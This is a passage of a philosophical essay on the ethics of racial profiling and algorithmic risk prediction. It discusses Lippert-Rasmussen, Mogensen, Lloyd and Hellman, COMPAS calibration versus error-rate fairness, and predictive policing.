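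A defender of the harm-based account can reply that the law's harm is temporary, because drivers learn to signal within a few weeks, whereas a profiled man can do nothing to avoid the next stop. But Mogensen could stipulate that the two policies produce exactly the same stops for the same people over the same period. The defender would then have to say that the policies are equally bad if their benefits are also equal, and that we react more strongly to profiling because of our experience of actual policing, where profiling has never occurred in a pure form. That may well be right, though most opponents of profiling don't believe it.

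### Mogensen's alternative

Mogensen wants to explain the stronger reaction without relying on harms that arise only if the profiling is publicly known. His first principle is that it is pro tanto wrong to treat someone worse because of a judgement about what they merit, when they are responsible neither for the trait on which the judgement is based nor for the fact that others use it in this way. Racial profiling breaches this principle whether or not anyone finds out. A director who wants a black actor for a black role does not breach it, because she infers nothing about talent from race. Police who follow a witness's description of a mugger do not breach it either, because if the man they detain is the mugger, he is responsible for their looking for someone of his ethnicity.

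By itself, the principle makes profiling no worse than the young man's insurance premium. Mogensen therefore adds a second principle, that there is more reason not to do something if it will form part of a pattern of similar acts that together produce or constitute a very bad outcome. One commuter's car makes no noticeable difference to a city's air, but each commuter has a reason not to drive because of what all the cars do together. Mogensen thinks racial oppression works in a similar way, and borrows the philosopher Marilyn Frye's comparison with a birdcage, in which no single wire would hold the bird. An unfair stop of a black driver belongs to such a pattern, unlike an unfair stop of a white driver. He admits that the second principle is controversial and that his conclusion depends on it.

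The two positions are closer than they look, because Lippert-Rasmussen can also count what a stop adds to everything else a person has suffered. Mogensen himself cites pages of *Born Free and Equal?* that discuss discrimination and cumulative harm. The two disagree about secret profiling that leaves nobody worse off, such as a check of police records that finds nothing and that the person never hears about. On Lippert-Rasmussen's Danish definition, a practice consisting only of such checks, carried out without prejudice, would not be discrimination.

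Mogensen argues that injustices can be part of a pattern of oppression even when they are harmless. He describes a man who is turned down by a racist employer, finds a better job elsewhere and laughs the matter off. Anyone collecting evidence of oppression, he says, would include the refusal. But the employer acted from prejudice, which unalloyed profiling excludes by definition, so the example does not quite match the case in dispute. The comparison with pollution does not help either, because each car adds something to the air, while a check that affects nobody seems to add nothing. Mogensen can still say that the check is one of the injustices that make up oppression. But it is hard to judge whether that makes it a serious wrong without already having a view about profiling.

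Lippert-Rasmussen could instead broaden the concept of harm to cover such cases, and his book considers several ways to do so. Mogensen warns that a concept broad enough to make the racist refusal harmful would probably also make harmless profiling impossible. That would answer the objection to the harm-based account but make the account less attractive, since its appeal was partly that harm seemed easier to recognise than disrespect.

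Ross, in *Profiling, Neutrality and Social Equality*, goes further than Mogensen and objects to some beliefs that nobody acts on. He gives the example of someone who leafs through a magazine at home and forms opinions about the people in the photographs from statistics about their groups. Ross thinks such beliefs are undesirable in themselves because they are at odds with social equality, and that one should normally suspend judgement. On a harm-based account, the reader has done nothing wrong unless the habit later affects how he treats people. Many will find this the more sensible view of the magazine reader, even if they would worry about a police officer with the same habit.

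### Lloyd's argument from blame

In *An Epistemic Objection to Racial Profiling*, the philosopher Alexandra Lloyd (2021) argues that profiling relies on naked statistical evidence, meaning probabilities that exist before or independently of the particular case. Such evidence has no causal connection with the case. It can justify a high degree of confidence, but not an outright belief. Blame requires an outright belief that the person is responsible for the act. She concludes that because reasonable suspicion in profiling often involves blame, it requires evidence that statistics cannot provide.

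Lippert-Rasmussen published a critical reply the same year. Aarhus University's notice of the reply, *Suspecting, Blaming, and Profiling*, sets out Lloyd's chain of steps but not Lippert-Rasmussen's objections to them, so the difficulties described here may not be the ones he raised.

The step from suspicion to blame looks doubtful. In the hypothetical city, 92 of every 100 minority members whom the police search are innocent. An officer who knows the figures does not think it likely that the next man is an offender, let alone believe it, and an unprejudiced officer has no reason to blame the man. He searches him because 8 percent is more than 6 percent. Lloyd says only that suspicion "frequently" involves blame, which may be true of real officers. But an objection to blaming people on thin evidence would mostly not apply to unalloyed profiling.

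Ross gives an example that separates wariness from blame. Nineteen of the twenty employees working on the deck of a cruise ship torture and rob a passenger, and nobody can establish which one was innocent. The authorities release them all, and one moves in next door to you. Ross thinks it would arguably be wrong to denounce him publicly, but reasonable not to leave him your spare key at first. You can be wary of him without blaming him, although the probability that he is guilty is far higher than any that a racial profile provides. Ross does not accept the same wariness in racial profiling, because repeated suspicion of a visible group can become oppressive. But that objection is about the effects of suspicion over time, and it would apply even if the police blamed nobody.

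It also matters what the belief is about. Lloyd writes of an outright belief that someone is worthy of suspicion, whereas Aarhus University describes a belief that the person did something blameworthy. Statistics alone do not justify believing that a particular driver is carrying drugs. They might justify believing that he is worth a second look, if that only means he is more likely than usual to be carrying them. To rule out that justification, Lloyd needs a more demanding idea of suspicion that already includes something like an accusation.

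Lloyd's argument may also apply to more cases than she intends. Airport police look for drug couriers among passengers who pay in cash, check no luggage and make short trips to cities where drugs originate. This profile also relies on what is generally true of such passengers, and most people do not mind it. Lloyd could answer that the passenger's conduct connects the evidence with the case in a way that race does not. But many innocent people pay in cash, and an officer who blamed them all would be making the same mistake.

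## Risk scores and predictive policing: the arguments from 2020 to 2026

American courts use risk-assessment software to estimate how likely a defendant is to offend again. The software combines many more traits than the airport profile of a drug courier, which is short enough for an officer to remember. Lippert-Rasmussen discussed it in an Aarhus University interview about such software, Fossum's *When algorithms discriminate* (2018). The interview opens with the killing of George Floyd, so it comes from 2020 despite its listed date.

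Courts may not enter a defendant's race into risk-score software, but they do enter details such as address, education, income, employment, previous convictions and the criminal history of the defendant's parents. Black Americans are more likely than white Americans to be unemployed and to have a conviction, so race still affects the sentence. Lippert-Rasmussen calls this indirect discrimination because nobody intends it. He adds that people who know about the unfair consequences and still support the software might be discriminating directly.

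Davies and Douglas (2020), in *Learning to Discriminate*, define direct racial discrimination as treating someone less favourably partly because of their race. They suggest that a policymaker could discriminate directly by choosing a program partly because she is indifferent to the harm it will do to a racial group. A policymaker who knows just as much about the harm may not discriminate directly if she regrets it but believes that the program prevents a great deal of violence.

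Lippert-Rasmussen also gives reasons for using the software. It costs less than the psychological assessments that courts used before, and he considers it more precise. Since much American crime takes place within racial groups, longer sentences for black offenders might protect other black people. He expects less crime in the short term but worse relations between black and white people in the long term. The benefits depend on accuracy, however. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai 2026) reports that COMPAS, the best-known program, is right only about 65 percent of the time. People with no expertise in criminal justice do about as well.

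Lippert-Rasmussen thinks it is probably unproblematic for the police to spend more on preventing violence among young men than among elderly women. He is more troubled by employers who prefer men because women on average take longer parental leave. His harm-based account could explain the difference, since the employers add to a disadvantage that women already have. He also complains that risk software treats a person as a number rather than an individual. By his own 2011 definition, though, a judge who considers the score along with all other relevant information reasonably available treats the defendant as an individual.

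### Calibration and false positive rates

COMPAS ranks offenders from 1 to 10 by their risk of reoffending. In 2016 ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, reported that its false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders it classed as dangerous, was 44.9 percent for black offenders but only 23.5 percent for white ones. Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, accepted the figures but replied that its scores were calibrated, meaning that black and white offenders with the same score were equally likely to reoffend.

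A hypothetical example shows how both sides can be right. Groups A and B have 100 people each. In group A 50 people reoffend, and in group B 20 do. In both groups, a high score means a 60 percent risk of reoffending and a low score means a 10 percent risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a high score | 80, of whom 48 reoffend | 20, of whom 12 reoffend |
| People with a low score | 20, of whom 2 reoffend | 80, of whom 8 reoffend |
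| Non-reoffenders with a high score | 32 of 50 (64%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Reoffenders with a low score | 2 of 50 (4%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |

The score is calibrated, yet people in group A who will not reoffend are more than six times as likely to get a high score as their counterparts in group B. This happens because many more people in group A have the traits that lead to a high score. No clever redesign would remove the conflict. Chouldechova proved, as *Bias in the Machine?* recounts, that calibration and equal error rates are incompatible when groups reoffend at different rates. (Perfect prediction would be an exception.)

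Equalising the errors can also mean missing more reoffenders. Suppose a court has only these scores and wants to lower group A's false positive rate to 10 percent. It could act on only 12 or 13 of the group's 80 high scores, chosen at random, and these would include 7 or 8 reoffenders instead of 48. With more detailed scores, the court would miss fewer reoffenders because it could choose the riskiest cases.

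### The argument from hiring

In its defence, Northpointe assumes that a fair score must be calibrated. Lippert-Rasmussen (2024), in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, argues against this assumption by comparing sentencing with hiring. He develops the comparison in detail in a closely related chapter, *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*.

In his example, 500 men and 500 women apply for a position. Past sexism has kept women from gaining the necessary experience, so 180 of the men but only 20 of the women are qualified. A hiring committee judges each applicant correctly 90 percent of the time, whatever their gender. It deems 194 men qualified, of whom 162 really are (84 percent), and 66 women, of whom 18 really are (27 percent). The committee's verdicts are therefore not calibrated, although its false positive rate is 10 percent for both men and women.

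Researchers often look for bias in hiring by sending employers identical applications under male and female names. They would find none in the committee's procedure, which Lippert-Rasmussen agrees is fair. To calibrate its verdicts, so that the men and women it approved were equally likely to be qualified, the committee would have to favour men. Even if it gave every man five extra points, the approved men might still be more likely to be qualified. Anyone who thinks fairness requires calibration would then have to accept that the men could complain of bias against them, which Lippert-Rasmussen finds implausible.

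If calibration is unnecessary in hiring, it is also unnecessary in sentencing, unless the two differ in some relevant way. Lippert-Rasmussen considers several possible differences. One is the use of a computer. He argues that this is irrelevant, because if a computer and a committee reached the same verdict on every applicant, nobody could complain that only one of the procedures was biased. Another is that the state shares responsibility for the causes of crime, whereas a private employer may have had no part in keeping women from gaining experience. He replies that people who care about calibration would still care about it if all black offenders were recent immigrants and injustice in their countries of origin had caused their offending. He admits that rebutting these suggestions does not prove that hiring and sentencing are alike.

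The immigrant example also shows how this argument differs from the reconstructed 2006 argument, which depends on the majority's own part in the injustice. If the injustice happened abroad, the majority has an answer when immigrants ask why their group offends more.

Some philosophers still treat calibration, or something close to it, as essential. According to the 2026 article *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, a computational procedure is non-discriminatory if it achieves equal predictive values across demographic groups. It seems a serious objection to this standard that the hiring committee's procedure would fail it, even though every applicant would have received the same verdict had they been of the other sex.

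But the hiring example gives little support to equal false positive rates either. The committee may seem fair simply because it responds to the same evidence in the same way, and COMPAS does this too. Lippert-Rasmussen takes seriously a similar argument by the philosopher Robert Long. Long argues that a black defendant whom COMPAS wrongly classes as dangerous would have received the same score if he had been white but otherwise identical, so unequal false positive rates give him no complaint about the procedure. Lippert-Rasmussen replies that, by the same reasoning, an unqualified man whom the committee rejects has no complaint about calibration, because an unqualified woman had the same 10 percent chance of approval.

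In the chapter, he suggests that courts could in principle adjust the scores to equalise false positive rates. He is more cautious in the 2024 article, where he allows that perhaps neither standard defines fairness. He does not recommend that judges make the adjustment, because preventing crime and keeping the courts legitimate matter too.

Long's comparison changes the defendant's race but leaves his address, schooling and job as they are. Lippert-Rasmussen concedes that if the defendant had been white, these would probably have been better too. He thinks this matters for social justice but not for whether the procedure is fair. Much of the concern about COMPAS is therefore about how some groups came to have more risk factors than others.

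### Hellman's duty not to compound injustice

Deborah Hellman offers a reason why this history should matter to a judge. In *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2018), she argues for a general duty to avoid making earlier injustices worse. Roughly, someone compounds an injustice by using its effects as a reason to burden its victims again. In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (2020), she distinguishes such limits on how we may treat victims from duties to compensate them or to build fairer institutions. A judge who had no part in the original injustice could therefore still violate the duty.

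Lippert-Rasmussen gave a paper on Hellman's proposed duty not to compound injustice at a Copenhagen workshop in November 2020. In his example, from Aarhus University's *Abstracts Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), women take longer parental leave because of unjust pressure, and employers who prefer men for this reason compound the injustice. He agrees that some duty is violated in many such cases, but doubts that it is Hellman's. According to Aarhus University's *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, he proposed a different explanation in a 2022 article, that we should not cause additional harm to people who are already unjustly worse off, and perhaps should also avoid implicating ourselves in injustice.

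The two duties usually condemn the same acts, but not always. Suppose two districts have suffered equally from unjust neglect. The neglect has led to burglary in one, while thieves come to the other because of a busy railway station. The police send the same extra patrols to both and stop the same number of innocent residents in each. They compound an injustice only in the district where neglect caused the burglary. On Lippert-Rasmussen's alternative, residents of both districts have the same complaint, because they are equally badly off and the stops harm them equally. Many people may feel that residents of the first district have a stronger complaint. To agree with them, he would have to rely on his more tentative suggestion about being implicated in injustice.

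He applied these ideas to COMPAS in an article for a June 2023 special issue of the journal *Res Publica* that he edited with Sune Holm, according to Aarhus University's *Special issue on Discrimination and Algorithmic Fairness* (2023). His main objection, according to the summary in Aarhus University's *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, is that one can compound an injustice without disrespecting anyone. In such cases, what he calls the proportionality duty, presumably related to the duty he proposed in 2022, fully explains why the act is wrong.

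Lippert-Rasmussen's doubts about Hellman's duty do not undermine the 2006 argument. A police officer who moved to the country last year can compound an old injustice by acting on its effects. Under the interpersonal test, she has an answer when residents ask her why the injustice persists, while voters who refuse to end it have none.

At the same workshop, Eidelson also doubted that compounding an injustice wrongs the individual. He worried more that decisions can entrench unjust patterns. This danger grows as predictions become more accurate, so better data would not remove it.

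### Forecasts about places and about people

Lippert-Rasmussen developed these arguments mainly for courts and employers. Applying them to predictive policing, in which police use software to forecast crime, is an inference from his work, except where other authors have made the connection.

Susser (2021), in *Predictive Policing and the Ethics of Preemption*, distinguishes forecasts about places from forecasts about people. PredPol uses the type, place and time of past crimes to forecast where and when crime will occur. Dozens of American police departments had used it by 2019, including the Los Angeles police, who adopted it in 2011 and stopped using it in 2020. Chicago police kept a list of people whom software had identified as likely to be involved in crime. About 13 percent of those on it had never been charged with a violent crime. Susser considers such lists a data-driven form of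 profiling.

PredPol's forecasts are not themselves racial profiling, since they use no information about residents. If the software sends patrols to a mostly black neighbourhood, white residents there are also more likely to meet the police. The forecasts may still discriminate indirectly. Zuiderveen Borgesius explains in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2020) that, under the European Convention on Human Rights, a neutral policy can do so without anyone intending it. Victims must first show that the policy affects their group disproportionately, which is hard if they cannot find out how the software works. The state can then defend the policy by giving an objective and reasonable justification.

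Forecasts about people can come much closer to racial profiling. Davies and Douglas, writing about sentencing, describe software that never receives information about race but finds a perfect proxy for it. A perfect proxy is a combination of other traits that captures the whole correlation between race and recorded reoffending, so that adding race would change nobody's risk classification. Such software literally discriminates by race if it is enough that a person's race caused the traits the software relies on, but not if the concept of race must play a part in the process.

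Davies and Douglas think this question matters less than whether using a perfect proxy is as wrong as using race openly. They conclude that it could be on some accounts of discrimination, and Lippert-Rasmussen's harm-based account seems to be one of them. If two programs lead the police to stop the same people, an innocent man suffers the same stop whether the program used race or a proxy for it. Open use of race might do additional expressive harm, but only if people knew about it.

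### Whether the data are accurate

Unalloyed racial profiling requires accurate statistics, and arrest records may not provide them. Lippert-Rasmussen notes that courts know how often offenders face new charges or convictions, not how often they reoffend. If the police are more willing to charge black people, the records could show a racial difference even if reoffending rates are the same.

This also weakens the argument from calibration. Suppose the figures for groups A and B actually count arrests, and the police catch everyone who reoffends in group A but only two out of three in group B. Then 30 members of group B have reoffended, not 20. A high score would mean a 90 percent risk of reoffending in group B but a 60 percent risk in group A, although the score would look perfectly calibrated to anyone who had only the arrest records.

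Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that programs like COMPAS also make the racial bias in their data worse. They conclude that correcting for this bias need not make predictions of actual crime less accurate, even if it makes predictions of arrests less accurate. In their view, reliable data exist only on who gets arrested. That claim seems too strong for violent crime, because many victims can describe their attackers.

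Forecasts can also distort the data that later forecasts rely on. Suppose two districts have the same number of drug offences, and each patrol records one offence a day. If the police send 60 patrols to one district and 40 to the other, they will record 60 offences in the first and 40 in the second. Software that distributes patrols in proportion to recorded offences will then recommend the same split, and nobody will learn that the districts have equal numbers of offences. If the software sends a more than proportional share of patrols to the district with more recorded offences, the gap in the records will grow.

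This problem is less serious when the data come from victims. The philosopher Duncan Purves points out that PredPol relied mainly on crimes that the public reported. Someone whose car is stolen usually does not know the thief's race, so it can't affect his decision to call the police. But reports might understate crime in black neighbourhoods. In one survey, 78 percent of white Americans but only 54 percent of black Americans said they would definitely report a violent crime they witnessed. A forecast of car theft may still come close to meeting the accuracy condition, while a forecast of drug crime based on arrests probably does not.

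The unalloyed case also requires that crime fall, which even accurate forecasts do not guarantee. Purves cites Atlantic City, where police concentrated on 1 percent of the city's area and crime fell by 36 percent between 2016 and 2017. But the city also improved security in those places, so the patrols may account for only part of the drop.

### When software supplies the crime rate

The 2006 argument applies whether a person or a computer calculates the crime rate. A majority that has neglected a district and refuses to repair it cannot answer the residents by saying that a computer made the forecast, because the residents can still ask why the forecast is so high.

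Software may still give the majority a better answer in some cases. If burglars have broken into three houses on a street this week, the police can send a patrol because the burglars may return. The patrol is then a response to recent crimes, not to a long-standing difference between neighbourhoods. Programs that nobody can interpret have the opposite effect, because officials who do not know why the software chose a street cannot tell residents whether neglect contributed to the choice.

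Purves objects instead that policing's benefits and burdens may be shared unfairly. Even accurate forecasts may expose innocent black residents to more stops, searches and police violence for the sake of general security. Risse and Zeckhauser would reply that the same communities benefit most when crime falls. Purves answers that people can refuse a benefit, and that once they do, others may not use it to justify harm done for the sake of those who refused. He borrows an example from the philosopher Jonathan Parry, in which a man in a lift would rather die than have a rescuer shoot the person sawing through the cable. The rescuer cannot defend the shooting by saying it was for the man's good.

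Purves thinks many black Americans have good reasons to refuse predictive policing, including distrust of the police and fear for their sons and grandsons. How much their refusal matters depends on how many refuse. In a Gallup poll he cites, 81 percent of black Americans wanted the police to spend at least as much time in their area as before, and 19 percent wanted less. If these figures carried over to predictive policing, most of the benefit would still count in its favour. But the poll did not cover software, and people who want more police may not want an algorithm to direct them.

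Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, suggests that the right to be treated as an individual is a right to a fair distribution of the burdens and benefits of the rule of law. An innocent person on a police list would then have a complaint that he lacks under Lippert-Rasmussen's definition, even if the police had considered all the available evidence about him.

### Cameras and forecasts

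In *Evidence Without Injustice*, Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) compare a program that forecasts crime from historical records with one that uses cameras spread evenly across a city. When someone reports a violent crime, the camera program searches nearby footage and directs officers to the scene. Both programs send more police to minority neighbourhoods if more crime happens there, but the forecasts seem less fair. They argue that Hellman's principle does not explain this difference, because injustice may also have helped cause the crimes that the cameras record.

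Loi and colleagues propose asking whether the evidence would still indicate crime in a similar world without the relevant injustice. Camera footage of an assault would, because a camera would record it the same way in a just city. Historical records often would not, if segregation and neglect explain why crime is concentrated in certain neighbourhoods, but records of thefts at a busy station would, since crowds attract pickpockets in a just society too. Loi and colleagues think COMPAS would probably fail this test because it relies on factors such as employment and earlier arrests.

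Applying the test requires a guess about a world that nobody has seen. Loi and colleagues accept this and ask only for reasonable confidence in that guess. The test applies to particular data rather than to a type of software. In a just city with evenly spread crime, the same forecasting program would receive different records and recommend spreading patrols evenly.

The test is harder to reconcile with Lippert-Rasmussen's emphasis on harm. Cameras may lead to fewer mistaken stops, but Loi and colleagues think forecasts would still seem less fair if both had the same false positive rate. An innocent resident stopped after a camera alert loses as much time as one stopped after a forecast, and may be just as frightened. If everything else is equal too, a harm-based account gives no obvious reason to prefer the cameras. Mogensen's lane-changing law raised the same difficulty, and a defender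 of the account could again say that our reactions reflect experience of actual policing.

Data that fail the test can still be useful. Loi and colleagues recommend caution before police use such data for punitive measures, but think that injustice strengthens the case for using them to help. A city could respond to a forecast by installing better street lighting or paying for mediation. Susser would similarly give forecasts about people to counsellors and social workers instead of the police. A majority that used its forecasts this way would find them much easier to explain to the people concerned, because it would be starting to repair what it had neglected.
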